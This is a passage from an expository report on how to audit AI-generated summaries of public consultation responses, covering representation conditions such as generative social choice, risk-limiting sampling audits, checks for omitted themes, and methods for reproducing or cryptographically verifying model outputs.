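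The choice of condition can also change which slate passes. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and two places on the slate. Each person gives a 3 to a specific statement that the other rates 0, and both give a 2 to each of two vaguer statements. The balanced condition accepts only the slate of two specific statements. Extended justified representation, a stronger relative of the original condition that adds up each person's ratings across the slate, rejects that slate and accepts the vague pair. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) proposes a further condition that requires a slate to be balanced and its statements to differ enough from one another.

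Some conditions are much harder to check than others. For plain justified representation with yes-or-no approvals, the auditor takes each unselected statement and counts the people who agree with it and with nothing on the slate. If any count reaches *n*/*k*, the slate fails. *Check, Please* (2026) points out that checking extended justified representation is coNP-complete even for yes-or-no approvals. No known method therefore quickly confirms every sound slate, although an objector who has found a neglected group can quickly prove that a slate fails.

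### Generative social choice

Committee elections start from a fixed list of candidates. Fish and colleagues treat every possible statement as a candidate and use a language model to search among them. Their method, generative social choice, relies on two kinds of question to the model:

- A **discriminative query** takes a person and a statement and returns the rating that the person would give it.
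- A **generative query** takes a group of people and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

In the town-centre example, the process first asks the model for the statement whose fourth-highest rating among the 12 people is greatest. All five statements tie, so suppose that the model returns D. The process adds D to the slate, uses discriminative queries to find the four people who rate it highest, who are the four opponents, and removes them from the pool. It then repeats these steps with the eight supporters and might choose A for the first four and B for the last four.

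With perfect answers, this process always satisfies the balanced condition. Suppose that four people all rate some other statement "good" or better, but the process matched each of them to a statement they rate lower. Just before the process removed the first of them, all four were still in the pool, so there was a statement that four people in the pool rated "good" or better. The generative query must then have returned a statement that its own four strongest supporters all rated "good" or better. The first person removed was one of those supporters, so she rates her statement "good" or better, which contradicts the assumption.

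The proof therefore assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings correctly and finds the best of all possible statements. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on survey answers about abortion policy from 100 US residents. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Nobody can measure the generative query in the same way, because that would mean searching all possible statements. The researchers compared the query's output with participants' own statements, but they used the model's predicted ratings to decide which was better.

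In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee survives such errors. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β steps and generated statements can fall short by up to δ steps, the process protects a group only if its members would all gain more than 2β + δ steps from some other statement. If both errors can reach one step, the gain must exceed three steps, which is a lot on a seven-point scale. If the generated statement also attracts only 80% of the supporters that the best one would, a group has to be 25% larger before it has a claim, so five people instead of four in the example. They proved that no method using queries with the same rating errors can guarantee a smaller gap.

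An auditor would need to know these limits, including β, which is the worst error over every person and statement. The average of 0.93 that Fish and colleagues measured doesn't bound β. So the theorem shows that better models give better guarantees, but it doesn't certify any particular slate.

Boehmer and colleagues also tried their process on drug reviews and on comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They couldn't ask the people who wrote them, so they used a separate GPT-4o prompt to estimate how each person would rate each statement. They checked whether any of 100 statements generated during the process would give a large enough group a shared complaint. Between 5% and 19% did, depending on the dataset, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods they tried. That is a clear improvement, but even one such statement violates the exact condition. The ratings from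 this prompt also correlated only weakly with those from the GPT-4o prompt used inside the process, so an auditor with a different predictor might reach a different verdict on the same slate.

Fish and colleagues propose a remedy for this, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the finished slate and on one another's statements, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds for a shared complaint. Because the votes replace the model's predicted ratings, errors in those predictions could no longer hide a failure. However, the vote covers only statements that participants wrote. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), who audit slates of questions for expert panels in *Question the Questions*, acknowledge the same limit in their own test, since a group might still prefer a question that nobody proposed. Their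 test also estimates each person's rating of a question from its similarity to the one that person submitted, and they have not yet confirmed those estimates with participants.

### Ratification

The organiser could also show participants the synthesis and ask whether they endorse it. Participants know their own views best, and they can say whether a text reflects those views without a theory of interpretation. The study of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts group statements, collected such endorsements.

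How much endorsement matters depends on what the synthesis is for. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that principles written by a private company lack democratic legitimacy even when the company publishes them, and that the public should help to draft them and be able to contest them. If a synthesis is a set of rules for a community to live under, its members' consent may matter more than whether it faithfully summarises their submissions. But if it is a report of what people said, their consent matters little, because a respondent who knows only her own reply can't tell whether a claim such as "most respondents opposed the fee" is true.

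A majority vote can also approve a text that leaves people out. In the town-centre example, the slate A, B, C would presumably win by eight votes to four, although it contains nothing that the opponents agree with. Requiring everyone's endorsement would protect them but favour bland texts. In the two-person example from Fish and colleagues, both people like only the vaguer statements.

People may also be easy to please. Fish and colleagues showed their five abortion statements to 100 new respondents and matched 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it to write five statements directly. That slate scored 78 on the same measure. The largest group with a shared complaint had five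 people for the first slate and nine for the second, and it would have taken 20 to break the balanced condition. These figures are good evidence that both slates fit US opinion fairly well. They are little evidence of whether participants would ratify a summary of their own words, because the raters had not supplied the answers.

### What an auditor can reject

A plurality election has one correct winner, apart from ties, but in the town-centre example the balanced condition accepts six slates out of ten. The auditor therefore checks whether a text is in the acceptable set, rather than whether it is the single right text, and the risk limit becomes the largest chance that a text outside the set goes uncorrected.

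An auditor can then reject the syntheses A, B, C and A, D, E. She has no grounds to reject A, B, D in favour of A, B, E, although a minister might respond to D with help for shops and to E with a discount for low earners. The operator can choose either, and may have an interest in which one appears.

If a condition accepts almost any text, the public learns almost nothing when a synthesis meets it. The organiser also has to choose the condition before seeing the synthesis, or he could announce whichever published condition it happens to meet.

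### Whether "audit" is the wrong word

Najera and colleagues doubt that there is a stable truth to check a synthesis against. They argue that experts who adjust a prompt until the output matches their own labels are often choosing among plausible readings. A comment may make several arguments at once, so no single theme captures it. They draw on annotation research that treats disagreement between readers as information about the text, rather than as a sign that all but one of them are wrong.

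The argument is strongest against the human recount. In Najera and colleagues' study, the models organised the comments quite differently when they could name their own themes, but the deep disagreements disappeared when they had to use the experts' 17 categories. Najera and colleagues think the categories suppressed the disagreements without resolving them. If so, high agreement between coders may show only that the categories left them little room to differ. The researchers' method, the Interpretive Audit Pipeline, finds the comments on which models disagree and sends those to a person. It does not determine whether a synthesis is correct, so calling it an "audit" could mislead a public that expects an audit to end in a pass or a fail.

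But many of the individual claims in a synthesis are true or false. A quoted sentence either appears in a submission or doesn't. "Some respondents said that the fee would hurt carers" is true if at least one submission says so, and "nobody mentioned disabled parking" is false if any submission mentions it. Counts of support and opposition are nearly as definite. The same four models that produced such different themes agreed with the human labels on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule between 92.7% and 95.6% of the time, averaged over five wordings of the prompt.

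An error rate of about 7% can change which side appears to lead only when opinion is close. Counting one comment for the wrong side changes the gap between the sides by two comments, so a 7% error rate can move the gap by at most 14 percentage points. A reported split of 65 to 35 would still show the correct majority, but a split of 55 to 45 might not.

Vaguer claims can often be made definite. "Cost was the main concern" can be checked if it means that more submissions mention cost than any other theme on a published list. The claim is then true or false relative to that list, and people can object to the list itself. Elections also depend on conventions, since officials need written rules for ballots with stray or incomplete marks. But identifying a theme such as power dynamics takes much more judgment than counting ballots, and two careful readers may apply the same definition and still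 disagree.

The sceptics' objection is strongest for choices that a synthesis doesn't state, such as which themes it includes and how much space each one gets. Even the use of space can be tested if the organiser adopts a rule for it. Boehmer and colleagues extend the balanced condition to a summary with a word limit. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, giving each opinion a statement of equal length satisfies plain justified representation, but the balanced version requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the majority opinion.

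## Sampling submissions to check what a summary claims and what it omits

Once an organiser has said exactly what "most respondents" means, an auditor can test the claim on a random sample of submissions, much as election auditors test a reported winner on a sample of ballots. This method carries over fairly directly to claims about how many people said something, but checking what a summary leaves out needs a separate calculation.

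### Turning sentences into averages

Stark's SHANGRLA method restates many election outcomes as claims about averages. The auditor writes a rule, which Stark calls an assorter, that assigns each ballot a number no less than zero. In a contest between Alice and Bob, a ballot for Alice gets 1, a ballot for Bob gets 0, and a ballot with both names or neither gets ½. Alice won if and only if the average over all the ballots is more than ½. Stark calls the claim that the average exceeds ½ an assertion, and the auditor tests it by trying to rule out that the average is ½ or less.

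*RiLACS* (2021) explains that plurality, approval voting and ranked-choice voting all reduce to one statistical question, whether a list of bounded numbers has an average of ½ or less. Many sentences in a synthesis reduce to the same question.

| Sentence in the synthesis | Number given to each submission |
|---|---|
| More respondents supported the charge than opposed it | 1 for support, 0 for opposition, ½ for neither |
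| Most respondents supported the charge | 1 for support, 0 for anything else |
| Respondents raised cost more often than noise | 1 for cost only, 0 for noise only, ½ for both or neither |
| More than a quarter of respondents raised cost | 2 if it mentions cost, 0 if not |
| Respondents raised cost more often than noise and parking together | Start at ½, add ¼ for cost, subtract ¼ each for noise and parking |

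The last two rows depend on being free to choose what number each submission counts as. If exactly a quarter of the submissions mention cost, and each of those counts as 2 and the rest as 0, the average is ½. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024) notes that, in general, auditors can turn any sum or difference of tallies into an assertion of this kind.

To write the rule, the organiser also has to decide what the sentence means. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 people support a charge, 2,500 oppose it and 3,500 take no side. The average under the first rule in the table is 0.575, so its sentence is true. The average under the second rule is 0.4, so its sentence is false. A reader could easily take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

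To check the claim "Cost was the main concern", an auditor has to test several assertions. If the list has 15 themes, the claim requires that cost was raised more often than each of the other 14. One sample can test all of these assertions, so the auditor needs only as many submissions as the hardest comparison requires. *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* gives an example from a 2021 contest in Minneapolis, where four assertions needed samples of 20, 27, 35 and 69 ballots, and 69 ballots were enough to test all four.

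Testing many assertions does not raise the risk of wrongly approving a synthesis, provided that the audit approves it only after confirming all of them. If one assertion is false, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming it, and therefore at most a 5% chance of confirming them all.

### How many submissions to read

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) proposed a simple test for a sample that auditors read by eye. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020) set out the test's stopping rule. Suppose the synthesis reports that 60% of respondents support the charge, and the auditor wants to confirm that more than half do.

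1. She starts a running score at 1.
2. She draws a submission at random and reads it.
3. If the writer supports the charge, she multiplies the score by 1.2, which is 60% divided by 50%. If not, she multiplies it by 0.8, which is 40% divided by 50%.
4. She stops and confirms the claim when the score passes 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5%. Otherwise she draws again.

If only half of the respondents support the charge, each draw is equally likely to raise the score by a fifth or lower it by a fifth, so the score stays the same on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. However long she plays, her chance of ever holding £20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every submission without raising the risk of approving a false claim above 1 in 20.

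If 60% really do support the charge, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0201, per submission. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.00, so the auditor should expect to read about 149 submissions. A sample of 150 with 90 supporters gives a score of 20.5, just above the required 20. The number needed varies widely, and roughly one audit in ten would need more than 300.

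As in elections, the size of the consultation hardly affects how large a sample the auditor needs. Lindeman and colleagues applied their test to 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median expected sample was 307 ballots, although millions of people vote in some states. The version above may draw the same submission twice. Huang and colleagues note that sampling without repeats saves little unless the auditor reads a fifth or more of the collection. Stark (2022) lists BRAVO's inability to sample without repeats as a limitation and notes that some laws require sampling without repeats.

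These calculations assume that the auditor reads every submission correctly. That is nearly true of ballots. Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, officials could interpret all but about 1 vote in 10,000. Readers of free text will do much worse. If they misjudge a writer's stance 15% of the time, they will record 85% of the true supporters and 15% of everyone else as supporters. When true support is 60%, the recorded share is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 57%, and the expected sample is about 305.

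| True support | Expected sample, no misreading | Expected sample, 15% misread |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 | 75 |
| 60% | 149 | 305 |
| 55% | about 600 | about 1,220 |
| 52% | about 3,740 | about 7,640 |

The misreading shrinks the measured lead over 50% to seven-tenths of its true size. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so it doubles at every level of support. Claims of a narrow majority most need checking, and to check them in a consultation of 10,000 submissions, the auditor might as well read everything.

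The table also assumes that she sets the multipliers for the share that readers will report. If she keeps 1.2 and 0.8 because the synthesis gives 60%, but readers find 57%, she should expect to read about 376 submissions. Below about 55%, the score falls on average, and she would probably end up reading everything even if the claim that most people support the charge is true. BRAVO reduces this risk by setting the multipliers for a share slightly below the reported one.

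Misreading can push a share from below 50% to above it only if it is more common in one direction. If it is equally common in both, it makes an audit slower but no riskier. Suppose that 48% support the charge, and readers mistake 5% of supporters for opponents but 15% of opponents for supporters, perhaps because many opponents open with a polite sentence about cleaner air. Readers will then record 53.4% support, and the audit will probably confirm a false majority after about 1,300 submissions. Even if the same people read every submission, they would get the same wrong answer. The risk limit therefore covers only the chance of disagreeing with a full reading under the same coding rules. Outsiders need to see those rules and the sampled submissions to judge whether the readings are fair.

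### Using the machine's own labels

If the aggregator has labelled every submission, the auditor can compare the label on each submission she samples with her own reading of it. Such comparisons would have greatly reduced the expected sample size in the California primary described earlier.

*Doing More With Less* (2025) describes a simple version that counts only whether the two readings match. If 60% of the submissions are labelled for the charge and 40% against, switching 10% of the submissions from for to against would produce a tie, so the claim holds as long as more than 90% of the labels are right. If the two readings always match, the auditor needs to check 29 submissions. If they differ on 1% of submissions, she should expect to need about 42, and if they differ on 5%, about 179, more than the 149 she would need if she ignored the labels.

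Readers' own mistakes count as mismatches too. If readers misjudge 15% of submissions, even perfect labels will match their readings only 85% of the time, and the audit will almost always go on to a full reading. The simple version works much better for ballot scanners, which rarely err, than for free text.

Stark's own comparison method tolerates labelling errors better because it records the direction of each error, so a label that understates support offsets one that overstates it. With 5% of labels wrong and the errors evenly split, a well-tuned test would need a little over 50 submissions. An organiser therefore has good reason to publish the label for each submission as well as the totals, even though the auditor may disagree with many of the labels.

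Some consultation tools report a margin of uncertainty that can be mistaken for the result of such a check. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that labels every response and then gives a 95% interval for each theme's share. The software calculates the interval by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the labelled responses and recalculating the share each time. Every resample uses the tool's own labels, so if the tool wrongly applies the "cost" label to one response in ten, the whole interval will be too high and the calculation will not reveal the error.

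### Submissions that have gone missing

Sampling also requires a count of submissions from a source other than the aggregator. Stark points out that without an upper limit on the number of ballots, missing ballots could have elected any candidate. When officials know the limit but can't find every ballot, his method counts each missing ballot in the way least favourable to the reported winner.

An auditor can treat missing submissions in the same way. Suppose the log shows 10,000 submissions but the file contains only 9,800, of which 60% support the charge. The auditor draws numbers from 1 to 10,000 and scores 0 whenever she draws one of the missing 200. The share she can prove falls to 58.8%, and the expected sample size rises from 149 to about 192. If 1,667 submissions were missing, she could not confirm a majority, because all of them might have opposed the charge. She can do the same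 with submissions that the organiser withholds for privacy, so withholding many of them makes his claims harder to confirm.

### Finding what the synthesis leaves out

In a consultation, the aggregator writes the list of themes, so a synthesis can leave out a concern that 800 people raised even if every claim in it is true. An election has no exact equivalent, because the ballot lists the candidates. Write-in votes come closest, and in the Minneapolis example the auditors' assertions treat all undeclared write-in names as one candidate.

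To check for omissions, the auditor can work out, as in older election audits, how large a sample has to be to find at least one error, because a single missing theme can be a serious fault if enough people raised it. The organiser has to decide how many is enough. If the threshold is 5%, the summary has to include every concern that appears in at least 5% of submissions.

The sample size then follows in three steps:

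1. If a share *p* of submissions raise a concern, a random submission lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random submissions all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. If there are *K* such concerns, the chance that the sample misses at least one of them is at most *K*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. To keep this chance at or below α, the auditor needs *n* ≥ ln(*K*/α) / −ln(1 − *p*).

For 15 themes, a 5% floor and a 5% chance of a miss, the formula gives 5.70 / 0.0513, which rounds up to 112 submissions. With a 1% floor it gives 568.

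| Floor | People, out of 10,000 | Sample to see one given theme | Sample to see all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 112 |
| 2% | 200 | 149 | 283 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 568 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 | 1,138 |

The sample size depends much less on the number of themes, *K*, than on the floor. Doubling *K* from 15 to 30 raises the sample from 112 to 125, so a poor guess at *K* does little harm. The sample is also good at catching points lost when a model summarises in batches. A point made by 200 people out of 10,000 could drop out of every batch summary, but a reader of 112 random submissions has about a 90% chance of seeing it.

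Seeing a theme once may not be enough, because a reader can easily mistake a single mention for an oddity. If each of the 15 themes appears in at least 5% of submissions, she needs to read 155 submissions to see every theme at least twice.

The Department for Transport developed a calculator for the same problem. Its staff simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of themes and responses, and recorded how many of the themes random samples of different sizes contained. They then fitted a model that predicts the sample size needed. For 5,000 responses, 15 themes, a 5% floor and at most five themes in one response, the calculator gives a sample size of 120. This agrees closely with the derivation, but the agreement depends on both using 5%.

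That 5% comes from advice by Savanta, a market research company, and the evaluation acknowledges that the results are "sensitive to this assumption". The department's consultation on driving tests drew an average of 25,600 responses per question, so a 5% floor would be 1,280 people. If 256 people (1%) raised a concern, a sample of 120 would have a 30% chance of missing it.

The simulation also counts a sample as complete if it contains at least 95% of the themes. With 15 themes, a sample must contain all of them, but with 20 or more, it can miss one.

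An auditor can test the list of themes as a whole, without guessing how many themes there are, by counting the sampled submissions that raise any concern missing from the synthesis. If 59 random submissions contain none, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all submissions raise an omitted concern, and therefore that no single omitted theme appears in 5% or more. A few submissions will always contain something unlisted. If 2% do, she should expect to read about 247 submissions before she can show that the share is below 5%.

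This test can fail for a harmless reason. If 8% of submissions each contain a different eccentric point, the unlisted total is above the floor although no single concern comes near it. The auditor would then have to group the points and run the same sequential test on each group. She can clear a concern that 1% of people share after about 121 submissions.

### What a sample cannot settle

Sampling is almost useless for finding a point that only one person made. In a consultation with 10,000 submissions, an auditor would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Yet that point could be a legal flaw in the proposal. The Department for Transport's tool looks separately for rare themes of high policy relevance, which the department calls "golden insights". After human review, its live pilots had produced 749 of them across 32 questions, compared with 480 main themes. An official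 can easily check a golden insight by reading the response it came from, but an auditor can't confirm from a sample of practical size that the tool found them all.

A search works better than a sample for finding unusual submissions that a summary omits. An outsider with the full text can search it using keywords or another language model. If the search finds an overlooked legal flaw, anyone can check the result by reading the submission that raised it. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the summary is complete, since the search may have missed something.

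Frequency is also a poor guide to how much a view should count. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so even a confirmed majority of respondents is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The department's internal guidance therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. This caution is sensible, but auditors can't check an undefined phrase against a sample. An organiser could keep the cautious wording and make it testable by publishing definitions in advance, for instance that "dominant" means more than half of the submissions and "common" means more than a quarter. A minister would still have to decide how much weight to give the dominant view.

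Finally, the sample needs blind review, because a larger sample doesn't help if the readers have already seen the tool's list of themes. They may sort what they read into that list, a risk of anchoring that the Department for Transport acknowledges in its live pilots. They are then likely to overlook a concern that the tool missed.

### When to stop sampling and read everything

As in an election, the audit has to end in a full count if the sample stays unconvincing. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) sets out a procedure in which auditors drop each assertion as they confirm it. They can switch to a full hand count at any time, because anything that makes a full count more likely can't increase the risk. Huang and colleagues suggest setting a maximum sample size and counting everything if the auditors reach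 it without confirming the result.

For a synthesis, the rule might run as follows:

1. Before running the aggregator, the organiser publishes the number of submissions, the coding rules, the floor for omissions, the risk limit and the meaning of words such as "most".
2. The organiser publishes the synthesis, with a list of its checkable claims written as assertions.
3. Officials draw a random seed in public, which fixes the order in which the readers take the submissions.
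4. Two people independently read the first 150 submissions without seeing the synthesis, and a third settles their disagreements.
5. The auditor tests every assertion and looks for unlisted concerns. If any claim remains unconfirmed, or any unlisted concern might reach the floor, the readers take another 100.
6. If doubts remain after 1,000 submissions, people read them all. Their result replaces the synthesis wherever the two disagree.

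With 15% misreading, a true claim of 60% support would reach the last step only about one time in 40, but a true claim of 55% support would reach it nearly half the time. This gives the organiser a reason not to publish claims about narrow majorities.

Reviewers in the department's pilots took between one and five hours per 100 responses. At that pace, one person could read 150 submissions in a day or less, but reading all 10,000 would take 100 to 500 hours. A question with 25,600 responses would take up to 1,280 hours. Few organisers will want to read every submission, so they have to commit to doing so before they know whether the sample's results favour them.

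The department's procedure has no such last step. If its reviewers find themes that the tool missed, they keep looking until they judge that no new ones are appearing. The department also makes a formal check of the labels optional, because it prefers that reviewers spend their time on the list of themes. That may be a good use of scarce staff, but the reviewers work for the organiser and decide for themselves when to stop, so an outsider cannot know how likely an error is to be corrected.

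Unlike election officials, an organiser can withdraw a claim. If the sample doesn't confirm that most people support the charge, he can write that opinion was divided and avoid the full reading. This is reasonable for a single claim, though the auditor should test the new claim too. It becomes a problem when the organiser tests many claims and keeps whichever ones pass. Each false claim has up to a 5% chance of passing, so if he tests 20 false claims, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%, even if the tests are independent. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor would have to limit the risk for each claim to 0.25%, which doubles the expected sample for a 60% majority to about 300.

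Adding a missing theme to a summary is harder than withdrawing a claim. The organiser can mention the theme immediately, but can't count the submissions that raise it until someone has labelled them all for that theme. The auditor then has to check those labels too.

Reading every submission settles every claim that the coding rules make definite, including how many people raised each unlisted concern. It doesn't settle how to group the concerns, because a second team might merge two of them and push their combined total over the floor. According to Huang and colleagues, officials have piloted risk-limiting audits in more than 50 elections in 14 US states and Denmark. Those pilots are good evidence for the sampling and the arithmetic, which are the same for text, but much weaker evidence that two teams reading the same submissions would reach the same result.

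## Experiments on whether the aggregation can be reproduced

Running an aggregator again and comparing the results looks like the simplest check on a synthesis. But people use the word "reproducible" for four different things:

1. The same machine writes identical text when it runs again.
2. A different machine with the same model writes identical text.
3. Another run finds the same themes, even if the wording differs.
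4. A different model finds the same themes.

Engineers can now get identical text from repeated runs on one machine, though this is slower. Getting the same text from a different machine is much harder, but an auditor can check the original text one token at a time. Themes are less stable. In the most detailed experiment on public comments, changing the model changed the themes more than rewording the prompt did.

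### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text. It often doesn't, because computers round when they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

Computers store most of a language model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September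 2025, gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

A model computes its score for each possible next token by adding many numbers, and the order of addition can change the score's last digits. This can change which token ranks first only when the top two are nearly tied. If it does, the rest of the text continues from a different token.

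Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in output to the number of requests a server processes together. A more common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many sums at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but ordinary server software produces exactly the same output when given exactly the same set of requests. The size of the group depends on traffic, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large groups, which changes the order of addition. The wording of a ministry's summary can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service when it was generated.

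Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add in the same order whatever the size of the group. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new kernels were slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for another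 server program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. These slowdowns matter little in a consultation, since nobody is waiting for the answer in real time.

Small differences matter more in an aggregator than in a single reply, because each stage feeds the next. Suppose a pipeline summarises 100 batches of submissions, and each summary has a 99% chance of coming out the same on a second run. All 100 will match only about 37% of the time. In the other runs, the merging step starts from different text. Theme labels should be affected less, since they are short and an error in one doesn't affect the others.

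### Checking the text on another machine

The rewritten kernels give identical results only while the hardware and software stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that real services use several types of GPU and different server programs. Using a model with the same name doesn't guarantee the same results either. The paper cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model called outside tools.

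An auditor with different equipment can feed the published text back into the same model and check whether the model would have chosen each token, given everything before it. Because each check uses the published text, one mismatch doesn't affect later checks. This also works with random sampling if the operator logs the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three open models, using two types of GPU and two server programs. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidate tokens. Even so, if each token independently had a 2% chance of differing, regenerating a 500-token summary would reproduce it exactly only about once in 24,000 attempts.

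The token check detected a cheaper version of a model, with each weight (a number learned in training) stored in only 4 bits, within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, took thousands of tokens to detect, and for one model they were hard to detect when the auditor's equipment didn't match the operator's. One page of summary is therefore enough to expose a crude substitution, but the auditor also needs the batch summaries to find a subtle one.

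The check could also expose hand edits. If someone changed "some respondents" to "most respondents" after the run, the altered token would stand out, unless the model had given "most" nearly as high a probability as "some".

A different method logs activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues detected the 4-bit version from only two tokens by using a compressed record of these activations. But the record shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. An adviser could write the summary by hand, run the model over it and log genuine activations. The organiser has to log tokens and seeds to show that the pipeline produced the summary.

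### Cryptographic proof of which model ran

Both checks need the weights, which companies that sell access to closed models keep secret. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that a customer usually lacks the seed too, as well as the full input, because the company may insert hidden instructions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that needs none of these, in which an auditor asks a service trivial questions many times and compares the spread of one-token answers with the known pattern for each model. The test can show that a service is not running the advertised model today, but not which model wrote a summary last month.

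A company can publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, which works like the hash of a file. It can then attach to each reply a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof, and in some systems they can do so without seeing the weights.

Until recently this was far too slow. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles about 110 tokens per second from the same model on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for open models that also covers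 random sampling from a fixed seed.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| GPU time compared with normal running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
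| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No |

The multiples in the third row use different baselines, so they don't rank the two systems.

Proving is practical for theme mapping. If labelling one submission takes 1,000 tokens, FlashProve would need about 25 hours on one GPU to prove the labelling of 10,000 submissions. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so even 10,000 requests of that length would cost about $640. Direct summaries are harder to prove because a batch of 100 submissions averaging 150 words comes to roughly 20,000 tokens, more than either system has proved. The organiser could use smaller batches, but the batch size affects which points end up in the summary.

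Both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic isn't exact enough. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from conventional software with the whole-number model's top choices, none matched at every position. An organiser who wants this kind of proof therefore has to write the synthesis with the modified model from the start. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although its developers also tested a looser check of every token and measured no difference in speed.

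Methods that require less computation also check less. *FlashProve-Next* keeps the ordinary model and proves a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song says the system does not protect against small tampering with the output, which is a serious gap for a synthesis, where changing one word can reverse a claim. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes revealing only the activations along a path through the network. Committing to a record of the run takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove a run with the older system zkLLM.

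None of these methods shows whether a synthesis is fair. A proof shows that a particular model produced a text from a particular input. It is still valid if the prompt was slanted or a filter removed half the submissions before they reached the model. Unless somebody else fixes the seed, an operator can also run the model several times and choose among the outputs, each with its own valid proof.

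### The same comments and four models

Najera and colleagues used their 1,260 comments on the US food-shop rule to test how much the results depend on the model, comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. Each model classified every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and labeled its main argument in one or two words.

The researchers wrote five versions of the prompt: a bare instruction, one with headings and bullet points, one that replaced key words with synonyms, one that told the model it was a senior policy analyst, and one that gave reasons and examples for each answer. They ran each version once on each model, for a total of 20 runs.

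The models matched nearly all of the 150 human labels on stance, but their lists of arguments barely overlapped. The study measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.13 between runs of the same model with different prompts, and 0.03 between different models. For two lists of 200 labels each, 0.13 means about 46 labels in common and 0.03 means about 12.

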